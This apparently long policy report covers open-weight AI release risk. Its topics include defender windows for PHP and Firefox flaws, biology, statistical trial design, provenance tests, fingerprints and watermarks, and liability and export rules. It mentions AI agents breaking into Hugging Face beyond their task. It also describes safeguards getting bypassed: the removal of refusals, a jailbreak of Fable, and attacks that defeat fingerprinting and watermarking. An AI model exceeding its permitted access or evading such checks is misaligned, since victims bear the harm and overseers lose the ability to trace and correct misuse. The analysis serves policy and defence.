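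Sceptics point out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. Tech Against Terrorism agrees but says that an altered model on a private computer now fits that description, and that there is no account for a company to close. It wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before an open release and to publish the results. It said it knew of no major release for which a developer had done this, though OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is at least a partial exception.

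### Do open weights help defenders more?

The best-known example in favour of open weights is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Closed models blocked its staff's requests, so they switched to an open-weight one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

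Nvidia cited the episode when it launched an alliance to provide defenders with open models (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, 2026). The episode is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will handle hostile material. Open weights are one way to provide that, and another is to give trusted defenders access to closed models with fewer filters. The Record reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face this access after the incident. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

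Defenders have to arrange vetted access before an attack. A well-known company can do this, but a small one that discovers an intruder over a weekend may not get approval in time. It also may not be allowed to send its customers' data to an outside provider. It could keep an open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face advises, if it had the hardware and someone who knew how to use it.

Attackers can set up the same model that defenders use. Axios reported that when GLM-5.2 came out, the security firm Graphistry recommended it for work close to frontier level, while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easy it was to jailbreak. In August Z.ai announced that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. That same week, according to Axios, researchers reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.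 There is no common measure for comparing the benefits with the damage.

Defenders had some of their clearest successes with closed models that they received before the public did. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the company used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox, all of which it fixed in a single release. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders could not afford to find them all. It says defenders can catch up if machines make every flaw cheap to find.

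Mozilla is unusually well placed to do this. It controls Firefox's code, employs people who can repair it, and can send updates directly to users.

### Ten weeks to repair PHP

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's maintainers had known about one serious flaw since an audit in 2024. Work on it stalled repeatedly because they could not agree on a repair that would not break other software, and they knew of no way to take control of a server through the flaw.

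Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit with OpenAI's tools at the PHP Foundation's request. By 11 August, a Calif researcher had found that the flaw was exploitable. Another firm, Wiz, found a second flaw. The coalition working on the repair planned to publish it on 22 October but moved the date to 21 October after word leaked.

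The defenders therefore had about ten weeks between finding the danger and publishing the fix. OpenAI calls such a period the "Defender's Window", which is much the same as an adaptation buffer. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, restricted access worked well here. But the case does little to support the claim that openness favours defenders, because the models OpenAI supplied were closed.

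Attackers moved within hours of the announcement. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and eventually millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Cloudflare had switched on protection for its customers nine hours before the announcement. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attacks, but Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaw widely. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

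The greater difficulty was getting people to install the fix. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of installations run unsupported versions of PHP. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and it issues no official fixes for the oldest versions. Another ten weeks of secrecy would have done little to protect a website whose owner had not updated it in years. In *a year to fix security*, jyn writes that finding and repairing flaws is now feasible and "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes".

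### When the fix gives away the flaw

Even careful software makers leave users exposed for a period they cannot keep secret. Firefox's code is public, for example, so a fix is visible before Mozilla sends the finished update to users. Anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw and attack users who don't have the update yet, which used to require scarce experts.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. Given access to public changes in Firefox's code, the model picked out the security repairs and built attacks on six successive releases. Each took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. The same approach failed against Chrome even after the team had spent about $100,000, so the result depends on how well a browser is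 defended. Epoch reported a flaw that all six Firefox attacks relied on, and Mozilla then fixed it.

Closed models had this ability first. By June, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could build attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. An open-weight model was doing similar work roughly four months later, though the two tests were different.

Once a repair becomes visible, users are exposed from the time an attacker can exploit the flaw until they install the update. If the attacker needs 2 days and users take 14 to install the update, they are exposed for 12 days. An attacker who needed three weeks would be too late. Software makers can use the months before an open-weight model catches up to change how they publish repairs, for example by shortening the delay before updates reach users or by not revealing together several repairs that an attacker could combine. After that, users'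 protection depends on how quickly software makers send out each update. Keeping the next model closed for another few months won't protect a company that still takes two weeks to send one out.

### Why biology is different

Dario Amodei's main example of a field where attackers have the advantage is biology, where he expects defence to take years even in the best case. In his Anthropic statement on open weights, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

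That history partly supports him. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, so designing and testing them took less than a year. Making enough doses and getting them to most of the world took much longer. A software company can copy a finished repair a billion times at almost no cost, but every vaccine dose has to be made, transported and injected.

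Amodei's comparison leaves out how slow a biological attack can be. The attacker has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which may fail repeatedly, whereas a hacker can try again within seconds. Good advice from a model shortens the attacker's work, but nobody has measured well by how much. OpenAI's results for protocol mistakes suggest that in 2025 models still struggled with the practical troubleshooting a novice would need most. A dangerous biology model could therefore be public for months before anyone managed to use it in an attack, which would give defenders more time.

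It would be unwise to count on tailored defences. If a contagious virus got out, people far from the target would fall ill before any existed.

### Where a few months are enough

Keeping Mythos Preview closed gave defenders about three to five more months to prepare for the abilities researchers have tracked. The table compares that with the time defenders' work would take. The times for this work are rough judgements, and a well-prepared organisation could work faster.

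| Field | What has to happen | Likely time | Are three to five months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and other software that updates itself | The maker finds flaws, repairs them and sends out updates | Days to weeks | Usually, if the maker has early access to a strong model |
| Software that other people install, such as PHP | Maintainers agree on a repair and millions of owners install it | Weeks or months for the repair, years for neglected sites | Enough for the repair, but not for everyone to install it |
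| Hospitals and power grids | Operators replace or isolate old equipment | A year or more | No, though they can deal with the worst weaknesses |
| Planning a conventional terrorist attack | Police and online platforms adapt to better-informed attackers | Unclear | Too late, since compliant models are already available |
| Pandemic viruses | Companies screen DNA orders; governments stockpile equipment and prepare vaccines | Months for some measures, years for others | Only for measures already well under way |

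Developers sometimes give defenders much less time than this. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A browser maker might fix several flaws in that time, but a hospital would struggle even to get a purchase approved.

The case for delaying a release is therefore strongest where a known group of defenders has the staff and authority to act at once. For hospitals and biological threats, a delay of a few months helps mainly if defenders began preparing long before it, based on a forecast. Where preparation would take years, anyone relying on restricted access has to show that the restriction can last that long. The record of open-weight hacking models gives little reason to expect that it can.

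### Evidence that would settle it

The obvious experiment is a trial with three groups of novices who attempt safe tasks resembling the steps of an attack. One group would have no AI, another the best model already available, and another the new one. In practice, a trial like this can easily miss a small marginal risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about

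*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. Telling 1% from 3% takes about 760 people per group. Telling 2.5% from 3% takes about 17,000, far more than anyone could recruit for weeks of laboratory work. A developer that runs a small trial and finds "no significant difference" has learned very little about whether its release is safe. Researchers can do better by measuring intermediate steps at which people succeed more often. If half of a group completes a step with the old model and 60% with the new one, fewer than 400 people per group would be enough.

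Real attacks would provide another kind of evidence. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They also make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Making these predictions in advance is useful because, after an attack, every side in the dispute will be tempted to say it was right.

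Such predictions need precise terms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a forecast about governments restricting the release of a model. When the American government suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The term "AI-enabled" could cause worse disputes, because an attacker who used a chatbot to translate a leaflet has used AI, even though the attack would have gone ahead without it.

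To judge whether a release added to the harm, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used, whether anyone had altered it, and whether an older model or a web search could have given the same help. If the attackers relied on an altered copy of a recent open-weight model for a step at which earlier models fail, that would be strong evidence for pre-release control. If they used a two-year-old model or a jailbroken closed one, restricting the newest open weights would not have stopped them. If they got in through a flaw the victim had left unfixed for months, that would strengthen the case for spending more on preparation.

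Police and security companies could collect this information without waiting for a catastrophe. They already investigate failed plots and minor break-ins, which are far more common than major attacks, and could record the same details for each one.

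## Tracing a harmful use and deciding who answers for it

After an attack that involved AI, investigators have to find out who carried it out and which model they used, and a court may have to decide who is legally responsible. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Police can arrest a hacker but fail to identify the model because the hacker has already wiped the computer that ran it. A researcher can recognise a model's writing in a ransom note without knowing who typed the prompt. A victim can win damages from a software company even if nobody catches the attacker.

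### What a closed service can learn about its users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, routing their traffic through machines in the United States.

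In another case, an account registered with a randomly generated email address exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Its operator logged in through proxies that a group of banned accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them, a scientist, had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic could link the account to the reseller from its records, but the scientist had access to Claude only through the reseller.

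Anthropic sometimes learned more from the messages than from the account details. A researcher who was redesigning toxins wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, and these showed that a national research programme supported the work. The researcher also asked Claude to keep the reports vague about which toxins were involved, a request that an outside inspector would not normally see.

These investigations also had serious gaps. The chikungunya platform reached Claude through a service that kept no record of requests or answers. Anthropic learned how the platform worked largely because the platform's developers also used ordinary accounts. After Anthropic banned those accounts, the operator returned within days. For its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps a 30-day record that closes the record-keeping gap, but none of the five biology cases involved either model.

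Identifying an attacker by the account they used can also lead to blaming a victim. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's access key for an AI service, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Even complete records do not establish what a scientist intended, because the same experiments could lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm, and it withheld their names. Its account is the only public evidence, and nobody outside the company can check its judgements without the names and messages.

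A company needs much less evidence to close an account than a court needs to convict someone. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, far too many to investigate in this way. Shared proxies or false payment details may justify a ban, but they do not show who used the account.

### What is missing when a model runs privately

In one of its surveillance cases, Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which uses AI models on the agency's own machines. If the subscriber had also done the programming with a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no messages to find.

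Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open-weight models cannot trace particular misuse to its source. Investigators therefore depend on other evidence, such as the victim's server logs, the malware, a ransom payment or a seized computer. A gang running a model as large as Kimi K3 would probably rent the 20 or more chips required, and the rental company would have a customer record. Someone using a small model on a laptop would leave no such record.

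Investigators can also infer less about the attacker from the attack itself than they used to. They could once treat great skill as a sign of government involvement, but Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable. The company found a lone activist and several unconnected criminals running campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled operators.

Even the attacker may be wrong about which model was involved. Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. An investigator who seized that customer's computer would have found records of Kimi, Moonshot's own model, rather than Claude.

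### Provenance tests

Provenance means which original model an altered model or an output came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test it by sending prompts to a suspect model:

1. Send the suspect and a known model the same prompts, and record the next word each one produces.
2. Count how often they agree.
3. Repeat this with unrelated models, which also agree fairly often because much language is predictable.
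4. Report a match if the suspect agrees with the known model significantly more often than the unrelated models do.

On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the models that people had derived from another, and 90–95% of its matches were correct. It therefore often works after ordinary fine-tuning, though the people who made these models had not tried to evade detection.

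Access to the weights makes a stronger test possible. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, even after extensive fine-tuning. Someone can disguise a copy by rearranging its weights without changing its answers, so the paper also introduced a test that matches the models' internal activity. This test still worked on disguised copies and when individual layers had been retrained. But a distilled model can have entirely different weights from its teacher, leaving no copied weights to find.

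An investigator with only a ransom note can't use either method. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible solution in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier, so the order of the training documents leaves a faint trace. The researchers repeated the last part of a model's training with the documents in different orders, then checked whether the original model predicted the suspect text better than the new versions did.

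A few hundred tokens were enough to identify the source reliably. But running this test requires the training data, its order and the means to repeat the training. For most leading open-weight models, only the developer has all three, and it may not want to prove that criminals used its model.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can also prepare evidence in advance by fingerprinting its model, which means training it to give unusual answers to secret questions. If a suspect service later gives the same answers to many of these questions, it is probably running a copy of the model.

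Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The fingerprints did not make the model noticeably worse, and they survived ordinary fine-tuning. Later that year, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues bypassed all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful.

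Fingerprints therefore work best against a company that has copied a model and done little to hide it. A distilled model would usually lack them, because it is unlikely to have been trained on the secret questions. They also do not help when a criminal runs the model privately, because an investigator cannot query it.

A watermark marks the output instead. In a common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Readers see nothing odd, but someone with the key can count the green words. If a passage has *n* words and *G* are green, the score is

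*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4).

About half the words in ordinary text should be green. A 200-word passage with 130 green words has a *z* of about 4.2, and roughly one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high by chance. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal.

The watermarking software that favours green words usually runs outside the model's weights, so a person with a downloaded copy can leave it out. Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights through training, but Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, found that none of the existing methods they tested survived common user changes such as fine-tuning and compression.

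A watermark can survive distillation, because a student model trained on watermarked answers may copy the pattern. That could help a developer prove that a rival used its model, which was hard to establish for Kimi K3. But Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, removed the inherited watermark by rewriting the training answers or by cancelling out the pattern as the student generated text. The second method preserved what the student had learned, so a rival that expects a watermark can avoid leaving this evidence with little loss to its model.

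### Why most matches can be wrong

Even an accurate test can mislead when there are many suspects. Suppose a provenance test catches 95% of true sources and wrongly flags 1% of other models. Investigators run it on 1,000 models, one of which produced the text. They should expect 0.95 correct matches and 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false ones, so the chance that any given match is correct is

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9%.

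The number of suspects is realistic, since Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method alone. With that many suspects, the 90–95% rate of correct matches in Nikolić and colleagues' experiment would not carry over, because it depends on how many of the models in the experiment were actually related.

Other evidence can make a match much more convincing. If a seized hard drive narrows the list to ten models, including the true source, a match is correct about 91% of the time. If a second test of the same accuracy were run on all 1,000 models, a model that both tests flagged would be the true source about 90% of the time. That holds only if the tests' errors are independent, but both tests may flag the same wrong model if it is another altered copy of the same original. If the attacker used a private copy that is not on the list, every match is false.

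A court should therefore hear how many models the investigators tested and how accurate the test is. Even a correct match does not identify the attacker, because thousands of people may have downloaded the same copy.

### One attack, five possible defendants

In an invented case, a developer publishes an open-weight model. A hobbyist removes its refusals and uploads the altered copy to a hosting site under a false name. A small company builds a tool on that copy for testing network security. One of the company's customers uses the tool to break into a hospital and lock its records. The hospital cancels operations and loses $20 million.

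| Party | What it controlled | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and the decision to publish | It should have foreseen that people would remove the refusals | Others altered the model and committed the crime |
| Modifier | The removal of the refusals and the decision to share the result | It created and distributed the dangerous version | Nobody knows who it is |
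| Host | The listing, warnings and removal of files | It kept offering the copy after learning of the danger | The law often protects sites that carry other people's material |
| Application builder | Customers, permissions and logs | It let the tool attack a network without proof of the owner's consent | It may be too small to pay |
| User | The target and the instructions | Deliberate wrongdoing, which is also a crime | The person may be abroad, hidden or without money |

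The user is clearly responsible, at least in law. The application builder is also a promising defendant, because it could have required proof of permission for each target. If the user had run the altered copy directly, the application builder would not appear in the table.

To win a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case. A defendant was careless if

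*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the reduction it would have made in the chance of harm, and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose the developer could have delayed publication for three months at a cost of $30 million, and this would have cut the chance of $1 billion in losses by five percentage points. The delay would have been worth $50 million, so refusing it looks careless. If an equally capable model was already public, the delay might have cut the chance by only half a point. It would then have been worth $5 million, and publishing looks reasonable. The marginal risk of a release can therefore decide a lawsuit as well as a release policy.

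The hospital must also connect the model to the loss. If the attacker could have done the same thing with an older model, the developer can argue that releasing the newer one made no difference. If investigators cannot identify the model the attacker used, the hospital may be unable to sue any developer, even if one was careless. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a patient harmed by a cancelled operation may have a stronger case than the hospital.

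### When someone else removes the safeguard

Product liability focuses on whether the product was defective. Courts have not settled when a downloadable model counts as a product, but they have long handled cases in which people removed safety equipment from machines, and they have decided those cases differently.

In a 1980 New York case, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the change. In 1998, after a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn users of the danger of removing the guard. In a 1984 case, New Jersey's highest court had been more willing to hold manufacturers responsible for alterations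 they could foresee.

Thousands of altered models are already online, so no developer could plausibly claim that the removal of refusals was unforeseeable. The harm is also foreseeable. Casper and colleagues report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

But a developer may foresee a danger without being able to design it out, and a design claim usually requires proof of a reasonable alternative design. After a biological attack, a victim's lawyers could point to filtered training data, which O'Brien and colleagues found cheap to produce. No comparable method exists for hacking, so in the hospital case the only sure alternative was not to publish. A court might well treat that as a decision about whether to sell the product at all, rather than a design choice.

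A warning would add little here. It helps a worker who does not know the guard is missing, but the hobbyist removed the refusals deliberately, and the user chose the copy because it lacked them.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and summarising its training data. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. If they cannot find out the original figure, they instead use a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models presumed to carry systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others.

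Under the rule, a small company that adapts a model to legal drafting doesn't have to document the whole model, but the rule is a poor way to find dangerous modifiers. If training Kimi K3 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as estimated earlier, the modifier's threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. At $5 per chip-hour, that much computing would cost about $7 million. Removing most of the refusals from an earlier Moonshot model cost less than $500. The hobbyist in the hospital case would almost certainly have no duties as a provider.

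Compensation falls under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. This rule has no computing threshold, so it could cover someone who removes a model's refusals. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include a model that a hobbyist shares without charge. It also compensates only individuals, so an injured patient could sue under it but the hospital could not.

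The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, follows a similar principle. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a deployer that substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it would face the same liability as a developer. The bill's definition of a deployer includes people who run a system for personal use, so the hobbyist could qualify.

The bill's wording may still let people who modify open-weight models escape liability. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer did not authorise. Many open-weight licences allow any change, so a hobbyist could argue that the developer had authorised theirs. A court would then have to decide whether a general permission covers removing the safeguards.

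### Proposals to make developers liable

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties but not this provision. The draft's details could easily change before a vote.

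What the provision covers depends on whether the law looks at the user's intentions or the developer's. If an AI agent sets out to test one company's network and gets into the hospital's, neither its user nor its developer intended the attack. This was the case when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In the invented case, however, the customer intended what happened, and a provision based on the user's intentions would not cover such deliberate misuse. A provision based on the developer's intentions might cover any use the developer had forbidden, including attacks with altered copies. Congress would also have to decide whether an altered copy is still the developer's model.

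Other bills raise the same difficulty. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, with civil and criminal penalties, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

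The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has written template bills for American states. One would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. This exception could reward weak safeguards, because the easier it is to remove a model's refusals, the more often an attack will involve an altered copy, for which the developer would have a defence.

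A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute would avoid part of this problem by making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not need to prove carelessness, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would also cancel contracts that force other companies to cover a frontier developer's liability. The main argument for strict liability is that victims cannot see inside an AI laboratory to prove what went wrong. A single hospital's $20 million loss would probably not count as a catastrophe, so the hospital's owners would still have to rely on ordinary law.

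Republican senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in 2025. Her RISE Act would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and what those models are meant to do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Companies that build on a model would know more about it, but a victim whose attacker can't be traced could have nobody to sue.

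### Does responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert's principle that responsibility should follow control makes sense for the application builder and the host. It is less clear how it applies to the developer, which controlled the model before release but has no control over the copies. If courts considered only who had control at the time of the attack, a developer could escape responsibility by publishing its weights.

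Several US states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that the company presented it as safe when it was not. OpenAI ran the service throughout, stored the conversations and could change the model at any time, so a court can ask what the company did once it knew of a danger. With gpt-oss-120b, a court could ask only about decisions OpenAI made before release and any warnings or updates it published afterwards.

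Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, divides responsibility in more detail. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he traces harm through five sets of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care people take afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model makes the first two and decides to publish, while others make most of the rest. On this view, the developer can be held responsible for choosing to publish the model, even though publishing ends the developer's control over it.

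A developer should therefore answer for foreseeable removal of its safeguards, but only as far as it could have acted differently before release. It would be at fault if it never tested the model with the refusals removed, ignored a dangerous result, or left out an affordable protection that would have lasted. It should not be liable merely because an attacker used its model. Otherwise a university that earns nothing from its downloads would face unlimited damages, while a foreign developer with no assets in the country could ignore the judgment. Courts would also have to protect honest testing. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss helps show that the company took care, but an opposing lawyer could use the same results to show that it knew the risk.

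### Making an anonymous modifier pay

American courts let victims sue an unknown person and then demand records from companies that may know who it is. The hospital could ask the hosting site for the hobbyist's email address, login records and any payment details. These might identify someone who never expected trouble, but they would not identify someone who used a throwaway address and a proxy, as several of Anthropic's biology users did. The uploader may also have passed on a copy that someone else altered.

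Finding the modifier might not help much. A hobbyist is unlikely to have $20 million, and a court elsewhere may not enforce the judgment. The threat of a lawsuit could still discourage people who publish altered models under their own names or make money from them.

When some defendants cannot be found, the amount a victim recovers depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the blame to the user, 25% to the modifier, 10% to the developer and 5% to the application builder. If each pays only its own share and nobody can find the user or the modifier, the hospital recovers 15% of its loss, or $3 million. Under joint and several liability, which the Future of Life Institute's product bill would authorise, the hospital could collect the full $20 million from the developer. The developer would then have to seek $18 million of that from the other defendants, and would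 be unable to recover most of it.

The first rule leaves an innocent victim with most of the loss, and the second makes a company that was 10% to blame pay nearly everyone else's share. American states differ on which rule they prefer. Compulsory insurance or an industry fund could compensate victims without treating the developer as responsible for all the harm, though small developers would need to contribute less than large ones. Either scheme would need clear rules about which attacks qualify, because claims that depended on identifying the exact model would often fail for lack of evidence.

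## Which access rules work when copies are out of the developer's hands

Access rules act before any damage is done, by limiting who can build, obtain or use a capable model. Lawsuits and prosecutions come afterwards and depend on finding someone to hold responsible. A government can apply access rules at seven points between chip manufacturing and an attack.

| Where the rule acts | Whom it reaches | What it cannot reach | Cost to legitimate users | After one leak or foreign release |
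|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers and the few buyers of thousands of chips | People who need only a few chips, or already have them | Higher prices and delays, mostly abroad | Slows the next model but not the copy |
| Training | Large developers at home | Foreign developers and cheap fine-tuning | Paperwork | Does nothing about the copy |
| Testing before release | Developers who cooperate or sell in the country | Developers who publish from elsewhere | Later access to new models | Can still tell defenders what the copy can do |
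| Publication of weights | Developers at home | Foreign developers and anonymous uploaders | No private copy for hospitals, researchers or startups | Stops only further releases at home |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face and similar companies | Private copies and file-sharing networks | Mistaken removals | Slows casual users |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies and their customers | People with their own machines, and foreign clouds | Identity checks | Hinders private use of very large models only |
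| Use | Account holders, and offenders whom police can identify | Unidentified people running a model privately | Refusals of legitimate requests | Filters affect only the provider's own customers |

Rules on chips or training need to cover only a few companies, but they take effect before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Rules on using a model apply when the danger is much clearer, but they may have to cover millions of people.

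Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. American governments have been reluctant to control publication itself. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open-weight ones. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but not to publish them worldwide. Gomes explains that the department thought at the time that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, and that courts have treated computer code as protected speech. In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule.

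*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but calls for free-speech protections in any licensing scheme either way. When American courts allowed film licensing, they required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A similar rule for weights would at least prevent an official from blocking a release by never answering.

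Rules for rented computing get less attention. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 large chips, so most criminals who wanted to run it privately would have to rent them. A cloud company could check these customers' identities without reading the model's output. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers but never brought them into force. Even good checks would be much less useful once an equally capable model could run on a laptop.

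### The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off a closed model completely. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone.

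Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic later gave that task to other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the government cut off access to the company's most capable models over help that people could already get from other models.

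Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned three days after the order that almost everything known about it was secondhand. According to one report based on a single source, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

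The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, said the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology because of the effect on business.

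Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Lawfare reports that it marketed the model on borderless access. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that America could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer models that nobody could withdraw, but nobody can monitor those models either.

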